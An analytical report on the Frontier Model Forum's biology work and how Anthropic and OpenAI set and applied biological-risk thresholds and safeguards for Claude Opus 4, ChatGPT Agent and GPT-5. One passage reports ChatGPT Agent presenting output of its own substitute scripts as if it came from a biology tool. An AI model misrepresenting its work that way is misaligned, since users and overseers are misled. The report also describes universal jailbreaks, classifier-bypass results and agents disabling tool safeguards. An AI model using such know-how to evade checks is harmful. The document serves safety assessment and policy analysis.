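# The Frontier Model Forum's biology work and its members' 2025 decisions to strengthen biological safeguards

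## The Forum's biology work and the thresholds its members use

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit through which leading AI developers share and publish safety practices. Its AI-bio workstream publishes short papers on how to tell whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and on what developers can do about it. Between May and August 2025, three Forum members announced that new models had come close enough to a biological danger threshold to need a special response. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5 as highly capable in biology, and Google DeepMind reported an early warning for Deep Think. Whether the Forum had a part in those decisions depends on its powers and on which documents came first.

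### Membership and powers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum on 26 July 2023. Google's copy of the joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, listed aims that included best practices for safe development and secure channels for telling other companies and governments about risks. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. In his June 2026 testimony to the US House of Representatives, the Forum's executive director still counted six member firms (Meserole, 2026).

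According to its *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum does not lobby, is funded by its members' fees and answers to a board of their representatives. It is small; its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year.

The Frontier Model Forum's published rules give it no say over a member's releases. The criteria in its *Membership* require a firm to disclose its guidelines for handling risk and to show that it has a safety review that could delay or suspend a deployment, but the firm runs that review itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result.

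Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body closer to a regulator than the Forum, which in 2025 could only advise. Citing press reports, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the new body would be modelled on FINRA, which polices US brokerage firms, and would set standards for testing before release. Its enforcement powers were still undefined in September 2026.

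### Frameworks, uplift and jailbreaks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or examine the model further. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs).

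Descriptions of biology thresholds are nearly always based on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources. For example, a model that can work out why an experiment failed may give considerable uplift to someone with no colleague to ask, while reciting a textbook gives none to someone who owns it.

The relevant threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.1, March 2025) is CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model above it needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against misuse by users and theft of the model by non-state attackers. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it, so unresolved doubt is enough to trigger the protections. The corresponding level in OpenAI's *Preparedness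 Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is High capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached that level using all the available evidence, and decides how much weight to give any remaining doubt. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Classifiers, the safeguard mentioned most in later sections, are separate models that read prompts or answers and flag or block harmful ones. They can catch requests that the main model has failed to refuse. Attackers try to get past both the main model and the classifiers with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that draw out answers the system should withhold. A universal jailbreak works reliably across many harmful requests. This is the main kind to worry about in biology, because making a weapon takes many steps and one leaked answer is seldom much help. Anthropic's policy includes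 a bounty for people who find a universal jailbreak.

### Evaluations, reporting and private exchange

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the programme aims to build shared understandings of threats, tests, thresholds and mitigations. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the member firms met bi-monthly, and their discussions informed the first three biology briefs. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes its funding for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, and for a laboratory trial with novices.

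On 20 December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published the first of the briefs, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts tests by method and by subject. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that are easy to repeat and compare across models. In red-team exercises, people probe a model interactively for harmful abilities. Controlled studies compare people who use the model with people who use the internet or other tools, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. Only controlled studies directly measure the uplift that the thresholds describe, so a benchmark score is a proxy for it.

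The tests cover subjects ranging from general scientific knowledge and reasoning to hazardous knowledge and the automation of laboratory work. The Forum notes that developers run most such tests before they add safeguards, to see what the model can do without them. The brief's appendix lists eighteen public evaluations, nine of them from member firms, so the brief largely named existing practices.

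The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, of 18 March 2025, recommends sharing information about evaluations more or less widely depending on how hazardous it is. Research questions, broad methods, main findings and limitations should normally be public. Detailed threat models and in-depth methods should go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. Specific weaknesses in a model should go only to the few parties who can fix them or need to know.

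Two points near the end of that brief are relevant to the 2025 decisions. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should give the public more detail than usual if it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. When results show that a model has crossed a threshold, however, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level, which may make the most important cases the hardest for outsiders to check.

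Ten days later the Forum announced a channel for sharing information privately. All its members had signed a voluntary agreement, open only to Forum members, to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The published terms cover biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives capabilities related to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as an example of such capabilities, and jailbreaks as an example of vulnerabilities. The current terms, on the Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing*, include the same categories.

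The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged material of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the exchanges had supported their efforts to make their systems safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use biological prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or harm. The publication gives no dates for the exchanges and names no firm or model. The public record does not show whether any member passed a test result or a safeguard design to another before the decisions of 2025.

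### The non-expert uplift threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's brief most relevant to its members' 2025 decisions to strengthen biological safeguards is *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published on 12 May 2025. The Forum compared the biological thresholds in all six members' frameworks and found that they were slight variations on the question of whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. It calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold and describes an emerging consensus around it among the firms and in the wider biosafety community.

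The Forum presents capability thresholds as the workable compromise between two alternatives. A cap on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. A maximum probability of catastrophe is closer to what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Developers can also start from specific attack scenarios and assess how far the model would help someone carry them out, as Meta does.

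The Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough for a novice to build a biological weapon, because the novice still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further risk assessment or safeguards. On this reading, a firm that announces its model has crossed the threshold is not saying that a novice could build a weapon with it.

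On evidence, the Forum asks for accumulation. One evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter, so developers should judge from several tests and other sources together. It proposes checking five abilities that correspond to known bottlenecks in making a biological threat:

- expert-level scientific reasoning, good enough to generate or assess ideas for a threat;
- help with acquiring materials and equipment;
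- help with design and formulation, for instance by troubleshooting a protocol;
- help with release or deployment;
- biological research and development that the model carries out on its own.

For each ability, the comparison is again with other available resources. The Forum wants the results read as a whole, but it gives no weights and concedes that the right combination of evidence is still unclear. Two firms could both follow this guidance and still interpret the results differently for a model that is excellent at troubleshooting protocols but useless for acquiring materials.

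The word "significant" has the same problem. Every member uses it or a near-synonym, such as "meaningful" or "material", to qualify uplift, and the Forum accepts that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift is too much. It suggests that the industry might benefit from agreeing on a definition. Anthropic says in a note to its policy that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it keeps a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would call for stronger measures, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Forum.

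There may be no natural place to set the threshold. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the virology test, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that dangerous capability is more likely to emerge along a spectrum of uplift than at a single clear line. If so, agreeing on what "significant" means would make firms' decisions comparable, but the chosen point would still be a convention.

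Several frameworks have additional thresholds for help to trained scientists or state programmes, but the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors.

### Compared with what?

The size of any uplift depends on the baseline it is measured against, and the members had chosen different baselines. The table gives the wording in force in May 2025. Anthropic restructured its policy the following year, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

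| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources at their 2023 level |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
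| Google DeepMind, CCL | An actor with few resources | Use dual-use scientific protocols, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | No baseline year |
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose novices complete some hazardous laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% with the online resources of 2023, 30% with all of today's other tools, and 36% with the new model. Divide the last figure by each of the others:

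- against 2021 tools, 36/10 = 3.6 times;
- against 2023 resources, 36/15 = 2.4 times;
- against today's other tools, 36/30 = 1.2 times.

If a doubling counted as significant, the model would cross the threshold against OpenAI's and Anthropic's baselines but fall well short against Amazon's. This cutoff is also invented, since no member's threshold in the table is a ratio. An assessor could defend any of the three figures under Google DeepMind's wording.

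Suppose that a year later other tools bring novices to a 45% success rate, and the next model brings them to 50%. The new model's uplift over those tools has fallen to about 1.1 times, even though half of all novices now succeed. Measured against 2021, its uplift has risen to 5 times. The Forum warns of this problem as a "shifting goalpost", because a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what people are able to do. Anthropic gives a similar reason for using a fixed year. It wants to measure risk relative to the world of 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models are creating.

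A fixed year has a drawback too, since it can overstate a model's effect. In the first version of the example, a model that added nothing to today's other tools would leave novices at 30% and still count as a threefold uplift on 2021. The Forum thinks a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run, and it leaves the choice open. The comparison is also difficult in practice because participants in a trial use the internet as it is at the time, and Anthropic concedes that its own comparison with 2023 is hard to make.

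A fixed year still seems the better choice for a threshold meant to warn of danger, because the threshold can still be triggered when competitors' models have become dangerous too. Anthropic and OpenAI address competitors in separate clauses, which let each company relax its safeguards if another developer reaches a comparable level without equivalent protections. OpenAI adds conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

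### Which came first

The members wrote their thresholds before the Forum wrote its brief. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and the Forum's link for Anthropic's threshold leads to the October 2024 version. Version 2.1, which included CBRN-3 and the 2023 baseline, took effect on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's framework is dated 15 April 2025. On 12 May, the Frontier Model Forum collected these texts in an appendix and drew its consensus from them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which governed the decision on Claude Opus 4, followed two days later, when the threshold was already at least six weeks old.

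That rules out the brief as the origin of the thresholds, but not the conversations behind it. Anthropic says it chose its priority capabilities partly on the basis of discussions with other companies through the Forum, along with commissioned research, expert advice and forecasts. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment draws "where appropriate" on feedback from outsiders, including academics, the US government and industry bodies such as the Forum. Both statements concern which dangers to track, and neither company credits the Forum for where it set its thresholds.

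OpenAI is more specific about the direct influence of other members. It says in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which capabilities to track. Firms could have converged on non-expert uplift as a threshold by reading one another's published policies, with little help from the Forum.

### Safeguards, agents and biological tools

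The Frontier Model Forum also published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* after a member had strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and the taxonomy came out on 30 July. The Forum groups safeguards by what they do. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, watch its inputs and outputs, or restrict who may use it. A developer can also support defences elsewhere, such as screening by the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

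Marks beside the techniques show how widely members had adopted them in their frameworks. Every member's framework includes refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, and some also include custom-trained classifiers, data filtering and staged release. The Forum labels other ideas experimental, including identity checks and "tar pitting", which means secretly slowing down or degrading the answers to a suspicious user.

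The Forum's example of a classifier safeguard is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from explicit rules about permitted and forbidden content. It also cites the ASL-3 deployment standard as an example of layered defence. It notes that classifiers can misinterpret their rules and that they slow responses. The Forum states that its list of safeguards is not prescriptive, and it does not claim to know the best combination.

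The fifth brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), appeared on 31 July 2026, roughly a year too late to influence the three firms' decisions. It covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks, that operate specialised biological software such as models trained on genetic data. The Forum separates two dangers. Agents may lower the barrier to entry by choosing and running tools that used to require training. They may also help experts design something more harmful than they otherwise could.

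The Forum advises developers to test agents and tools together, since either may look harmless alone, and to check whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. Monitoring also has to change, because warning signs may be scattered across tool calls, code and data access, where a classifier that reads one prompt and one answer would miss them. Safeguards inside the biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them. For riskier work, the Forum suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review. It also wants assessments to cover trained experts and agents that act with little human involvement, in addition to the non-experts described in the 2025 threshold, who now have software that can do part of the laboratory planning.

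## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, its first use of that standard for a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic had not established that it was, but the company's policy requires ASL-3 in either case.

### The rule

Under its policy, Anthropic can rule out the need for ASL-3 protections only after it maps the most likely ways to misuse a model and runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Testers have to try hard to draw those skills out, using versions without safety training. They also forecast whether later improvements could change the result before the next round of tests. If a model does not pass, Anthropic must also check that it does not need ASL-4, the next level up, which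 concerns help to state weapons programmes.

Anthropic called its decision precautionary, but only the preparation was voluntary. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them working before it had to use them. Once the tests on Opus 4 failed to clear the model, the rule required the protections.

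Anthropic had kept Sonnet 3.7 at ASL-2, its baseline, because it judged the model sufficiently far below the ASL-3 threshold, though it noted some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, also stayed at ASL-2 because its gains over Sonnet 3.7 were more modest.

### The evidence

In the most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times.

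Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That seems right with groups this small. Anthropic gives both the control and the Opus 4 averages as plus or minus 13 points, and a control average of 22.5% instead of 25% would have put the uplift at exactly 2.8. With the control group at 25%, the trial could not have shown a fivefold uplift, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

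The trial is weaker evidence about real attacks. All participants made critical mistakes, and Anthropic accepts that a written plan doesn't show whether someone has the practical skill, access to materials and persistence to carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people followed basic protocols. It found no uplift from Claude, but the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well too, so the pilot provides little evidence either way.

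Deloitte's biosecurity staff also tested the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Both new models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

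Two long virology tasks tested the models as autonomous agents. SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped develop the tasks, which required a model to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. The table lists the scores on these tasks, each from five attempts, alongside the results of the other main tests.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
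|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant risk from 5× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |

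Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one virology task and fell well short of the threshold on a test of weapons knowledge, though Anthropic had little confidence in the human grading of that test. In another test, no model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results that it considers too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the decision.

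The decision on Sonnet 4 was less clear-cut than Anthropic's summary suggests. Both of its virology scores were in the middle band, which calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's scheme. Participants in the planning trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome. The case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 rested mostly on the planning trial and the judgement of Deloitte's experts.

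### The safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert attacker would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and so would need a universal jailbreak that does not make the answers much worse. Anthropic's policy requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, but acknowledges that a stricter reading is possible.

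The main safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers. Anthropic listed uses that were prohibited, clearly permitted, or potentially legitimate but relevant to the threat. It generated artificial prompts and answers for each category and trained language models on them to block the harmful ones. The company's announcement describes the classifiers as covering CBRN weapons in general, but a note in the fuller account limits their initial scope to biological weapons.

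Anthropic's best evidence that its classifiers work comes from a public challenge to get past an earlier version, which blocked information on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours each on average. Anthropic warned that the Opus 4 classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests.

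Several other measures support the classifiers:

- Offline monitoring examines conversations afterwards with more powerful classifiers, which can find jailbreaks but cannot stop an answer in time.
- The bounty for universal jailbreaks pays between $1,500 and $26,000, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks that nobody has reported.
- For rapid response, Anthropic generates variations on a known attack and retrains the classifiers on them, often within ten days. In one test this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocking on a set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.
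- Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from the classifiers, and Anthropic vets them by hand.

Anthropic did not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker working for months could still have a fair number of days with a working jailbreak. The protection therefore depends heavily on interrupting the attacker's work, on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse, and on monitoring to detect persistent users.

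More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who stole them could run the model without classifiers. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out under these limits would take a long time, giving security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary.

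Anthropic did not design these measures to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. They protect less against threats that need only a little guidance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was trying to block only the most pernicious uses, such as those that could cause a pandemic, not every biological weapon that could kill people. The security standard also does not cover the company's most privileged insiders or states that specifically target it.

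### The Forum's expert meeting

To work out this picture of the attacker, Anthropic says it consulted people with biosecurity experience from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, including at a meeting that the Forum organised with a broader set of experts. It calls these consultations "key" to meeting the threat-modelling requirement of the ASL-3 deployment standard. According to Anthropic, they underscored that most of the risk lies in long processes with repeated interactions.

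This is good evidence of some influence on the safeguards. The focus on universal jailbreaks follows directly from the view that attackers need sustained help, and the Forum's meeting was one of the places where Anthropic heard or tested that view. It is harder to tell how much the meeting added. Anthropic uses "key" to describe all the consultations together, and elsewhere it names Deloitte and SecureBio first, then adds that a Forum workshop "also informed" the threat models. It gives no date or list of participants, and does not say what it would have done differently without the meeting.

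Anthropic published much of the design in October 2024, well before the launch and two months before the Forum's first biology brief. These ASL-3 plans, still available on its page of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), include real-time classifiers, later monitoring, rapid response to jailbreaks, access rules for trusted users and a second person's approval for access to model weights. The plans do not mention the undated meeting, though it could have taken place before they were published.

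Anthropic attributes its decision to activate ASL-3 to Opus 4's test results and credits the Forum only in connection with safeguards. Nothing in this record shows that the meeting caused the decision, though it could have had an indirect influence. The policy also requires threat modelling when Anthropic assesses a model's capabilities, and expert advice about attackers could have influenced the choice of tests, but Anthropic does not say that it did.

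The system card's one other link to the Forum is the Virology Capabilities Test, which major developers share through the Forum. The test cannot explain the decision to apply ASL-3 protections either, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on it and stayed at ASL-2, and Anthropic considered the test saturated by the time it assessed Opus 4.

### Reception

Perrigo's launch-day article in TIME, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quoted Kaplan as saying that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". His comments are more alarming than the system card, given that all the participants in the planning trial made critical failures. Kaplan also said that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky. Perrigo noted that the policy was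 voluntary and that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying.

Some coverage, such as Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), mostly relayed the company's explanation. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, called the safeguards a reasonable reaction to what Anthropic had found.

The sharpest criticism came from the journalist Garrison Lovely. His article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) recalled that the company's 2023 policy had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic now had a model under ASL-3 and had not published those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that any change needed the board's approval.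 Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped the commitment, but "quietly" is only partly fair. The policy's changelog records the change under 31 March 2025 and gives the reason that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come grouped in levels. But the summary on the company's website mentions only a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

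The omission mattered because Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. It ran tests for this, and Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on most of them. The creative biology test had no clear passing score. Without the published criteria that Anthropic had once promised, readers had to rely more on the company's judgement.

A second complaint, raised in the comments on Lovely's article, concerned a change that Lovely considered the more significant retreat. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

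Anthropic argues in the changelog that the threat behind CBRN-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable but leaves out that a single thief could publish the weights and give many people an unguarded copy. Anthropic considers that route in its safeguards report and judges it unlikely. Given the timing, it is also unclear whether the company could have met the older standard by launch day, and Anthropic does not address this.

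### After the launch

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2 if the model was below the threshold. On 5 September, Anthropic still described the protections as precautionary and had applied the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. Its version history, which runs to May 2026, records no finding on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so the question seems to have been left unsettled.

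It mattered less after Anthropic rewrote the policy. When introducing version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The July 2026 text, version 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says in it that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did.

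In Anthropic's current plans, the nearest equivalent to CBRN-3 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections it provisionally adopted in May 2025, including classifiers at least as robust as the original ones.

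Anthropic still uses its AI Safety Levels to describe the safeguards on existing models, but no longer uses them to set specific controls for future ones, an approach it found too rigid. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. Anthropic has replaced the ASL-4 standard it promised in 2023 with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

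## OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High capability

On 18 June 2025, nearly four weeks after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach High capability in biology. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability at its release on 17 July, and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, on 7 August. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

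### From the warning to the decisions

At the time of the warning, OpenAI placed its reasoning model o3 below High, though o3 had early versions of the planned safeguards. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach High. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he was more worried about people replicating threats that experts already know than about entirely new ones. He said the safeguards needed to be close to perfect, and that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be good enough.

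ChatGPT Agent combined two earlier products, one that wrote research reports from many sources and one that operated a web browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors, but that they were "already on the cusp" of High capability. Recent gains that might look minor individually could together take a model over the threshold.

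This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, it might never find a jump large enough to trigger the safeguards. But the argument does not explain why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT Agent rather than one model earlier.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability and found the safeguards sufficient. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's caution was a matter of judgement, because its framework, unlike Anthropic's policy, does not require the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the question is unresolved.

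### The evidence on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI ran most of its capability tests on a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained not to refuse. The table compares the results with human experts' scores.

| Test | Expert baseline | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% on average | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
| Fixing errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 42% median, 54% consensus | Best of the models tested, but below both baselines |
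| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | Between the two baselines |

None of this clearly separates ChatGPT Agent from o3. The best evidence of a difference came from SecureBio. It picked ten questions from its World-Class Biology test that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Ten questions is very few, and choosing ones that o3 found hard gives any other model an advantage. Still, the result fits SecureBio's overall finding that the agent was better than o3 at tasks that required finding and combining many sources, and about equal elsewhere. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent failed the same 15 hard questions that o3 usually failed.

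Two SecureBio virologists found that the agent could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, and could locate obscure publications. It was less reliable with specialised software. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it came from the tool. The product also seemed to change during SecureBio's testing and began answering after one short step of reasoning, which lowered its scores on two other tests.

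OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its knowledge as close to a specialist's, but expected it to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. These views do not fit neatly with a threshold about novices, though the experts were most concerned about a resourceful, persistent novice.

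On help with entirely new weapons, which belongs to the higher Critical level, specialists from Signature Science found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

### The novice quiz

OpenAI's only controlled comparison of people with and without ChatGPT Agent tested the agent's safeguards. The participants had no background in biosafety, and contractors trained in other sciences did most of the work. Each participant took two one-hour quizzes on creating a known biological threat, one using search engines and other ordinary resources and one using the agent as well. Graders marked their long written answers for accuracy and detail.

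| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First topic | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second topic | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect exceeded a Cohen's d of 0.6, which it calls a large effect. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. On the first topic, the published margins imply a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a d of 0.6 would be a gain of roughly 13 points. The actual gain was 5.8 points, a d of about 0.26. The tests gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, so OpenAI could not show that the effect exceeded 0.6 on either topic.

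These results are evidence against a large effect, but they do not rule out a smaller one. The margins of error range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the first topic, and from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11 on the second.

The participants also used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on. A low score could mean that the model had little to offer or that the safeguards blocked its help, so the quiz is weak evidence about whether the underlying model had High capability. It is better evidence about the finished product, but OpenAI goes too far in citing it as the reason to think that users could not collect dangerous knowledge piece by piece over many sessions. An hour-long quiz cannot test that, especially since OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months.

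### Safeguards in layers

As Anthropic had done, OpenAI designed its safeguards with a persistent attacker in mind and concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. It worked with biosecurity experts to map the steps towards a biological weapon and identify where a model could help. It then sorted biological content into three categories: assistance with weapons, dual-use help detailed enough to be dangerous, and general scientific explanation.

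As the first layer, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to keep answers on dual-use topics general. A fast classifier then checks whether each piece of content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model, called the monitor, classifies the content and determines whether the user may see it. These checks cover all the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

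Automated systems and human reviewers also look for users who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans them and may notify the police in extreme cases. It offers a bounty for universal jailbreaks and has a team to fix reported weaknesses. It was also building a trusted access programme for biodefence and life-science researchers. Vetted customers would get detailed answers on dual-use questions, though the system would still block help with weapons.

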